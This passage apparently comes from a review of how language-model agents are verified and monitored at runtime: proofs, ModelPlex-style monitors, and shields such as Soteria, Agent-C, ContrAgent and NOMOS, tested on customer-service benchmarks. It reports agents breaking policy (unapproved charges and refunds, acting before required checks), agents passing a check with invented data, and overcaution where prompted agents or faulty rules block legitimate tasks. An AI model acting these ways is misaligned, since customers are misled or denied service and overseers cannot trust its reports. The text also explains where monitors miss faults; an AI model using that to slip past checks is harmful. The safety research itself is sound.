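The refund proof is about subgoals, so the agent can change its plan as long as it still meets them. If it obtains an approval and then forgets the order, subgoal 2 fails at hour 2, and the shop has 70 hours to make the refund another way. A proof about a particular plan is more fragile because it covers only runs that follow that plan.

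A language model may also act against information it has just stated. In one run that Huang examined, a telephone company's agent read twice that a simulated customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes. It said there was plenty of data left, then charged two dollars for more. The sale could be justified only if the customer had used up the allowance. The agent had checked the usage and the price first, as the policy required, so a check on the order of calls did not flag the sale. A separate check on whether the facts supported the sale flagged it.

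In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) says that proving the agent stays safe under every plan the model might generate may be intractable, or possible only in a trivial sense. He recommends enforcing the important rules in a small mechanism outside the model. Engineers then have to verify only that mechanism, which is much easier.

### ModelPlex: testing whether the proof still applies

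The most developed combination of proof and monitoring comes from research on computer-controlled machines. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts with a proof that every run of a model is safe, then derives from the model a test of whether the real machine is still behaving as the model allows. The proof applies to the machine as long as it passes the test. If the machine fails, a backup controller takes over.

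Their example is a water tank whose level must stay between zero and a maximum *m*. A controller measures the level *x* and chooses a flow *f*, which is positive when water comes in and negative when it goes out. It chooses again after at most ε seconds. The model allows any flow that satisfies:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

The upper limit ensures that the tank cannot overflow before the controller's next decision. If the tank holds at most 100 litres, contains 98, and the controller runs at least every 4 seconds, the inflow may be at most 2/4, or 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex derives three monitors from such a model:

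- The *controller monitor* checks each decision before it takes effect. It would reject an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, which could bring the level to 101.2 litres.
- The *model monitor* compares successive measurements. After 2 seconds at 0.5 litres per second, the level should be 99 litres. If the sensor shows 99.6, the tank is no longer behaving like the model, perhaps because a valve is stuck.
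- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a decision would remain safe if the machine deviated from the model by a limited amount. If the real flow can be 0.1 litres per second higher than intended, even 0.5 is too much, because the level could reach 100.4. An inflow of 0.4 would be safe.

The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, when the tank may already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer reject monitoring only the safety condition for the same reason, since nobody can prevent the overflow once the level exceeds the maximum.

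The model monitor must check whether any run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. This would take too long to work out during operation because the model contains loops and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore reduces the question to an arithmetic test beforehand and proves that any pair of measurements that passes the test fits the model. For the tank, a pair passes if the flow was within its limits, the new level was the old level plus flow times time, no more than ε seconds passed, and neither level was negative. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime by filling in the measured values.

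The guarantee also requires a known limit on how far the real machine can deviate from the model, and a safe action to fall back on. Without that limit, the monitors still detect deviations whenever they take a measurement, but the backup controller may not keep the machine safe. The sensors must also measure the relevant quantities, although *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose state is only partly observable.

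Monitoring the shop takes less mathematics than monitoring the tank, because the premises of the refund proof already have time limits that a monitor with a clock can check directly. The fallback is harder for the shop, which cannot make the bank pay the way the tank's controller can close a valve.

### Similar systems for language-model agents

The closest counterpart to ModelPlex for language-model agents is the system that He, Desai and colleagues (2026) present in *Soteria*. It works in four steps:

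1. A language model drafts a contract for each tool and a set of rules about the order of calls. People check both against the written policy.
2. For each task, the agent writes a plan in the form of a graph, with conditions that determine which branch to take.
3. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every call satisfies the tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules. It assumes that each tool's result will satisfy the tool's postcondition.
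4. During the run, a monitor checks every call before it goes out and every result when it comes back.

If a tool's result violates its postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the proof relied on that postcondition. This applies the idea behind ModelPlex to tools. The agent may normally depart from the plan, but Soteria's monitor checks each unplanned step against the rules and blocks it if it would break one. A stricter mode allows only the steps in the plan.

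In tests on 207 tasks with four language models, no run with Soteria broke a specification, while the best competing method reached 93% compliance. Soteria enforces these specifications itself, so the result mainly shows that the monitor works as designed, and is weaker evidence that the specifications capture everything the policies require.

Soteria's contracts also have limits that matter to the shop. He and colleagues give the example of a payment tool whose postcondition guarantees a confirmation number, but the test system described earlier would return one too. Each contract covers only the inputs and outputs of a single call, so it cannot cover what the bank does over the next 48 hours.

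Prior proof can also fail when facts change while the plan is running. In the paper's main example, an airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the plan receives the current time as an input when it starts. If the booking is 23 hours and 50 minutes old at that point and the agent cancels it 20 minutes later, the cancellation is too late. A check that relies on the age stored in the plan will still pass, because that age is under 24 hours.

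*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model's reliability as the assumption to check. It uses Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs, to prove that each workflow step's precondition follows from what earlier steps should have established. The proof assumes that the model can complete any step whose precondition holds. After the run, Lean4Agent examines the recorded steps to see whether the model did so and, if not, which step failed.

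A program can easily check some conditions, such as whether an output has the right format. Lean4Agent uses a language model to judge conditions stated only in plain language, so these judgments can be wrong in the same ways as those of other model judges. Another component uses the diagnosis to rewrite the workflow and try again, which improved results on difficult programming tasks by 7.47% on average. Part of that gain may come from the second attempt and from the benchmark's test results, which the component could use when rewriting it.

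A third system, AgentGuard, updates its model during the run. According to Dantas and colleagues, it learns a Markov decision process (a Markov chain with a choice of actions in each state) from the agent's behaviour, then uses model checking to estimate quantities such as the probability of a failure. This avoids relying on an outdated model, but the estimates are limited by the behaviour observed so far.

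Soteria and Lean4Agent check conditions on individual steps. The shop's assumption about the bank covers two days in which the agent may take no steps, so the shop would need a separate monitor for that assumption.

### Dividing the work

Barke and Murali propose a general division between checks made before the run and checks made during it. Before the run, software can examine the prompts, tool descriptions, policies and workflow together. For example, it might find that the prompt tells the agent to issue refunds for returned items, but no tool shows whether an item has arrived. Each part looks harmless by itself, but the agent would have no way to know whether to issue the refund.

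During the run, the monitor checks the facts of a particular case, such as whether a returned item has arrived. The check beforehand establishes only that the agent can find this out. In one example, an agent tries to refund $127 for order 4821, although the records show that the customer has not yet shipped the item back. The monitor blocks the call, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return.

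Barke and Murali also say that if the same violation keeps occurring, someone should review the prompt, the tool contract or the rule. Mitsch and Platzer similarly treat frequent alarms from the model monitor as a sign that the model needs revision. Barke and Murali's plan for dividing the work is sensible, but their paper is an essay without experiments, so it doesn't measure how well the plan performs.

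Huang examined 456 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a telephone-support benchmark (114 tasks, four runs each), adding one kind of evidence at a time.

| Evidence added | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's test of the outcome | 231 |
| Check of the log against 19 policy rules | 391 |
| Check that facts in the log support certain actions and claims | 401 |
| Predictor trained on outcomes of other runs | 407 |

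Each added method flagged runs that the earlier ones had missed. No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang does not count them as compliant, because they could contain faults that none of the methods looks for.

The large increase from the rule check partly reflects information that no monitor would have had during the run. Four of the 19 rules depend on the benchmark's description of the fault, which the agent never saw. These four account for 307 of the 540 violations, or 57%. The model also dates from early 2025, so the number of violations is weak evidence about current agents. The finding that different methods catch different faults is more likely to hold for newer agents.

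The rule against restoring a line after its contract ends applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it tested only the outcome. The predictor, trained on the benchmark's scores, caught 161 of the 231 failed runs but none of the 30 violations. When it was trained on violations of this rule instead, it caught 22 of them. Huang concludes that two methods that rely on the same labels should be counted as a single source of evidence.

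He also tested a shield, which he calls a gate, on the recorded runs, and it rejected all 30 restorations. It added nothing to the total of 407. But the log alone shows only how often the agent broke the rule, while the gate ensures that no future run can break the recorded version of it, provided that every call passes through the gate and the gate has the records.

Huang keeps such claims in a ledger that marks each requirement as established by the evidence, addressed by some method but not established, or not addressed by any method. The restoration rule has separate entries for the agent without the gate, where it is unmet, and the agent with the gate, where it is established. Evidence from one system doesn't count for the other. Replaying old runs also couldn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

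The shop's rule against early refunds could count as established once a shield covers every payment route, but the 72-hour goal would need separate evidence from the bank's records, no matter how reliable the shield was.

### Which method finds which fault

The following table applies both methods to the refund example.

| Fault | Proof before the run | Check during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subgoal | Found, because the proof attempt fails | Found only when an affected order misses the parent goal at hour 72 |
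| False domain assumption | Not found, because the proof takes the assumption as true | Found by hour 50, if the monitor can observe the money |
| Departure from the plan | Not found, because the proof covers only runs that follow the plan | Found when the agent breaks a rule or misses a deadline; a shield can block a forbidden call |
| Dead end, such as the closed card | Found, if the model includes the tools and their failures | Found at hour 72, or earlier if the monitor has the same model |
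| Wrongly evaluated predicate | Not found, because the proof uses only the predicate's name | Usually not found, because the monitor uses the same faulty test |
| Wrong goal | Not found, because the proof takes the goal as given | Not found, because every run can satisfy the goal |

Both the proof and the runtime monitor can miss a wrongly evaluated predicate because both rely on its value. Suppose the test for *valid request* doesn't recognise an old type of return label. Requests from customers with that label never count as valid, so the parent goal requires nothing for them. The proof is correct and the monitor reports no violation, but these customers don't get their money.

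Tuan and Sanyal report a case from a Vietnamese bank, where an agent compared new customers' names with a United Nations sanctions list. The agent missed two matches because a faulty rule for converting names to plain Latin letters dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A monitor that used the same converted names would have missed them too. The bank discovered the error in a trial before deployment. One case doesn't show how often such trials succeed, but a test with known answers can find this kind of fault because it doesn't depend on the faulty rule.

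Even a correct test can receive the wrong events. Barke and Murali point out that software can often summarise the same run in more than one way. Suppose the shop's agent delegates a refund to a second agent, the approval arrives, and the second agent then pays. A log that records the refund at delegation shows a refund before approval, while one that records it at payment shows a permitted refund. The shop has to decide which event *refund call* refers to before it can interpret either verdict.

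A wrong goal is harder to find because nothing in the system contradicts it. Suppose most customers who return a faulty kettle would rather have a working one by the weekend than a refund. The shop could refund all of them within 72 hours, with a sound proof and accurate predicates, and still not give most of them what they wanted. It would learn this from complaints, or from asking why it had promised refunds.

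## Whether blocking forbidden actions helps an agent reach its goal

A shield that blocks a refund until it is approved protects the shop, but the customer still hasn't received the refund. The agent may then request approval and issue the refund, or it may give up.

Researchers measure the result with the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with no rule broken on the way. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, calculate it over *n* runs as:

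safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

Here successᵢ is 1 if run *i* ends in the right state, and violationᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule during it. Suppose the shop's agent pays the right refund to 80 of 100 customers but skips the approval in 30 of those cases. Its plain success rate is 80% and its safe success rate is 50%. If a shield blocks the 30 unapproved refunds and the agent then gets approval for each one, safe success rises to 80%. If the agent gives up each time, safe success stays at 50% and plain success falls to 50%.

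### Results that appear to conflict

Sah and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and an online retailer. A second copy of the agent's model checked each proposed action and sent any objections back so the agent could revise the action. On the retail tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, this verifier intercepted 94% of forbidden actions. But safe success stayed below 5% in most settings.

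Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, their solver-based shield, on the same benchmark and got a more favourable result. They report that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compliance with the policy rose from 77.4% to 100% and task utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. Their utility measure counts only tasks that the agent completed within the policy.

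These utility averages do not follow from the paper's results for the two domains, so the domain figures are safer to compare. Each cell gives the safe success rate without the safeguard, then with it.

| Safeguard | Model | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based verifier (Sah and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% → 0.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| | GLM-4-9B | 2.6% → 2.9% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 11.3% → 42.1% | 12.0% → 39.3% |
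| | Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| | GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

Neither study found that a safeguard lowered safe success in any row, but their results differ on how much safeguards helped.

Xiao and colleagues tested their contract-based shield, ContrAgent, on SOPBench with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured success on tasks that the procedure permits and safety on tasks that it forbids.

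| Safeguard | Success on permitted tasks | Safety on forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompted agent refused too often, and the second model blocked too many actions. The contracts avoided both problems with almost no drop in the success rate. Because the researchers have a tie to Sponsio Labs, an independent run on these tasks would make the result more convincing.

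How much contracts reduced success also varied with the number of constraints on a task. With one or two constraints, the success rate was 78% with contracts and 93% without any safeguard. With ten or more, both rates were 100%, while the prompted agent's was 18%.

### How often agents recover from a block

Sah and colleagues report low recovery rates. The share of runs with at least one block that still succeed ranges from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to near 0 on retail tasks, though the retail figure comes from only three cases. A second measure in the same paper, based on 157 retail runs, gives 17%.

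Recovery rates should also be compared with overall success rates, because these models failed most tasks anyway. With the same verifier, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 23% of all airline runs and 21.5% of all retail runs, only slightly more often than after a block. Across both models and both versions of the verifier, the success rate was 21.3% in runs with neither a block nor a tool error, 18.7% in runs with a block but no tool error, and 7.7% in runs with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more blocks and more errors, so blocking may not have caused even these gaps.

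The verifier also missed many violations. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in about 74 retail runs under the version with the policy rules, only about 27 of them after a block. A later audit found just two of the 74 safe, so in more than 40 successful runs the agent broke a rule and the verifier blocked nothing. In some runs the agent satisfied a check with invented data, which the audit counted as a violation. The 94% interception rate therefore cannot cover everything the audit covered, and the low rate of safe success is probably due more to missed violations than to what agents do after a block.

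More attempts would not have helped much. Over 95% of the 2,414 series of blocks consisted of a single block. Only 28 runs reached the limit of three blocks in a row, after which the system let the last proposal through, and one of those runs succeeded. Planning and verification together multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8, which is part of what Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax.

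### Plain success and tasks that require a refusal

Safe success can rise without more customers getting what they came for. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of retail runs and achieved 76.5% safe success. Some of the 7.0% of runs that broke the policy may still have ended in the right state, so plain success was between 76.5% and 83.5%. With Agent-C, every run complied, so plain and safe success were both 80.5%. The change in plain success could therefore be anything from a fall of three percentage points to a rise of four.

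The range is wider for the airline, where 30% of unshielded runs broke the policy. Plain success there was between 42.0% and 72.0% without the shield and 43.5% with it.

Other researchers have measured plain success, and some found that it rose. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains how this can happen on a benchmark that scores the final state of a database. If an agent cancels a ticket against policy and the airline's software accepts the call, the final state is wrong and the task fails. Blocking the call keeps a correct outcome possible. Four hand-written checks that block such calls raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, from 29.6% to 42.0%.

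Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar effect with a system that turns a written policy into fixed checks. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model as the agent, the system reduced the share of state-changing airline calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. Under a more lenient reading of the rule on customer confirmation, the starting share was 36.8%. The agent also became significantly more likely to succeed in two, three or four attempts in a row.

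The results for their second model, Llama-3.3-70B, show why such gains should be interpreted carefully. With the checks in place, its state-changing calls fell from 413 to 28, yet its success rate rose significantly. An agent that makes hardly any changes can score well because many of the airline tasks require none. *PolicyGuard* (2026) classifies 24 of the 50 tasks as ones the agent should refuse and 26 as ones where it should act.

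The shop would see the same pattern if half its test customers asked for refunds on items outside the return policy. A shield that blocked those refunds would raise the success rate, even if the agent served customers with valid returns no better than before. A test should therefore report the two groups separately, as SOPBench does. On its permitted tasks, success stayed about the same.

### The right outcome by the wrong procedure

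The choice of rules also affects safe success. Xiao and colleagues used their contracts to examine recorded τ²-bench runs by four models, without blocking any actions. For each task, they checked whether all four attempts reached the right outcome and whether all four also followed the procedure. Claude 3.7 reached the right outcome in all four attempts on many tasks, but it did not follow every rule in all four attempts on any task.

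| Domain | Right outcome in all four attempts | Also no rule broken | Also no rule broken, leaving out one formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 59.6% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36.0% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecom | 25.4% | 0% | 19% |

The formatting rule forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. In retail, this one rule accounts for almost the entire gap between the first two columns. Breaking it would matter little to a shop, since an agent does so just by writing "let me check" while it looks up an order.

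Other violations are more serious. In telecom, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of its successful runs. GPT-4.1 reached the right airline outcome in all four attempts on 40% of tasks, but did so without breaking any rule on only 28%. These figures exclude rules that depend on the airline's database, because the contracts covered only rules that a monitor can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls.

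A single safe success rate counts a formatting error the same as an unapproved refund. Results for each rule would let the shop pick out the violations that matter to it and see whether a shield prevents them.

### Stronger and weaker models

With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B's safe success on retail tasks rose by almost 31 points, even though it is smaller than both of Sah and colleagues' models. This is evidence against the explanation that their results were poor because their models were too weak to find a permitted alternative after a block. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only four points with Agent-C, probably because it already followed the retail policy in 93% of runs.

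A model's strength still affects what it does after a block. ContrAgent was just as safe with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but success on permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68%. In SOPBench's healthcare domain, even the stronger model sometimes gave up after receiving the shield's message when it could have tried again, which helped reduce success from 90% to 83%.

A weaker model behind a good shield would probably obey the shop's refund rule as reliably as a stronger model, but leave more customers without their refunds.

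### Who does the checking, and with what records

The kind of checker seems to matter more than the size of the agent's model. Sah and colleagues' verifier is a language model that judges the conversation as text. Other model-based checkers also did poorly on retail tasks. When Kamath and colleagues used the guard model DynaGuard to check Qwen3-32B, safe success fell from 25.5% to 9.6%. On SOPBench, the second model reduced success from 91% to 24%. But DynaGuard raised safe success for Qwen3-14B on airline tasks from 14.7% to 24.0%.

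Access to stored records is another possible explanation. Agent-C can look up who owns an order and how the customer paid, while a checker that reads only the conversation must rely on what the agent and the customer wrote. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests a shield that compares every proposed change with the airline's current database. In 100 runs, the shield let through no change that broke a rule, and it would have allowed all 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions.

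These results show that database checks can be accurate, but not that they caused Agent-C's gains. In Kamath and colleagues' comparison, AgentSpec's rules had no database access. Qwen3-32B still had slightly higher safe success with them than with Agent-C on airline tasks (38.7% against 35.8%), though much lower on retail tasks (37.4% against 53.3%). ContrAgent did well on SOPBench using only the record of calls and their results. Database access is probably most useful when a rule depends on facts that the trace does not contain.

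### What the agent learns from a block

A message that explains the block could help the agent correct itself. ContrAgent's message names the contract and can suggest the required next step, such as checking the policy first. ContrAgent doesn't lengthen the agent's prompt, so on SOPBench the agent presumably learned the procedure from these messages alone. The agent succeeded on 90% of permitted tasks, which suggests that it usually acted on the messages.

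However, Sah and colleagues' verifier also gave reasons, so explaining a block does not guarantee a good result. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the explanation by running the same shield with two kinds of message. One contained only the fact that the call had not gone through, and the other added the broken rule and a hint. They tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench and measured plain success.

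| Model | No shield | Bare denial | Denial with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The explanation helped four of the five models and reduced repeated attempts at the same blocked call. With it, agents later carried out 48 blocked actions in a permitted way, compared with 34 without it. But the average gain was only two points, and each model attempted each task only once per condition, so chance could account for some of the differences, possibly including the largest model's worse result with an explanation.

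Overall, the shield with explanations did not change success significantly compared with no shield, and there was little for it to correct. Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 calls that changed the database against their rules, in 28 of the unshielded runs. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, the unshielded agent made 234 such calls. The two studies used different rules and models, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they suggest that blocking raises success most where an agent often makes forbidden changes that ruin the outcome.

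A shield could also find a permitted call itself. Suppose 60 units of an account's 100-unit budget have been spent, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. Sankar and colleagues' software can search for a permitted alternative, such as spending 40, and prove that the policy allows it. It found corrections for 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by a wrong value, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents in their live tests did not receive these corrections. Spending a smaller amount also helps only if it still serves the user.

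### Rules that block the route to the goal

Sometimes no message can help because the rule itself is faulty. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules from a written policy, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools the agent needed for authentication, so no run could get past the first step.

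NOMOS found such structural faults in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the retailer, and corrected or removed them. Its checks compare each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. They cannot catch a rule that works as written but forbids legitimate actions, so Yu and colleagues also replay the rules on recorded runs that ended successfully. One rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to its tool in those runs. The shop could likewise test a new shield on last month's correct refunds before switching it on.

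Even a deliberate rule can block legitimate tasks. In a simulated bank from the AgentDojo benchmark, NOMOS forbids payments to anyone the user has not named or paid before. This rule stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also stopped a legitimate payment to an account number that appeared only in the user's bill. Without any attack, the task success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

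Sankar and colleagues measured a much larger loss on DTap, a benchmark for attacks on agents. When the agent had permission to read records but not change them, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom domain, where the harmless tasks required no changes, success stayed the same. The permissions caused the loss, so a better message or a stronger model could not have recovered it.

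### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the main findings in their 2026 survey with GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels of certainty. They rated seven of nine claims "Very Low", the lowest level. These include the claims that enforcement reduces safe success, based on Sah and colleagues' study, and that temporal-logic enforcement achieves 100% compliance in narrow domains, based on Agent-C and AgentSpec. The rating means that larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures, not that the claims are false.

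The first claim is too strongly worded, since safe success in Sah and colleagues' study was already near zero without the verifier and did not fall when it was added. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of those figures. They cite a benchmark for web, mobile and household agents on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while following all the safety rules, but no shield blocked actions in that test. On another benchmark, an agent designed for safety substantially narrowed the gap between safe actions and completed tasks.

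They also suggest that blocking might make an agent worse because models may rarely encounter refused actions in training, and so may make more errors after one. If each error leads to further unfamiliar situations, the number of mistakes over *T* steps could grow in proportion to *T*² instead of *T*. None of the studies in their review tests this idea, and Sah and colleagues' finding that blocks rarely came in long series gives it little support.

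Results on newer models are mixed. Plain success rose when Yu and colleagues added their checks to Gemma 4, but fell when Sankar and colleagues added their shield to Qwen3.8-27B. Both models are small compared with the leading models of 2026. Yu and colleagues also work for the company that developed NOMOS.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed several things at once, including the model, the checker, the message and the rules. A better experiment would stop each run at the agent's first forbidden call, save a copy of the simulated environment, and continue from that copy under four conditions:

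- The call goes through.
- The shield blocks it without a reason.
- The shield blocks it and explains the rule.
- The shield blocks it and names a permitted next step.

Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of blocking, and the others would show what each kind of message adds. Researchers could repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models. They would need to apply the same audit to every run and separately report plain success, safe success, and the results for permitted and forbidden tasks.

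Continuing from the same point would also remove much of the noise. In the test of the airline database shield, ten attempts succeeded without the shield and failed with it. In six of the ten, the shield refused nothing, so ordinary variation between runs explains the difference.

Testing the checker itself would require running the agent from start to finish, because when a checker misses a forbidden call, there is no block from which to continue the run. One group of runs could use a language model as the checker, a second could use fixed rules applied only to the trace, and a third could use the same rules with access to the database.
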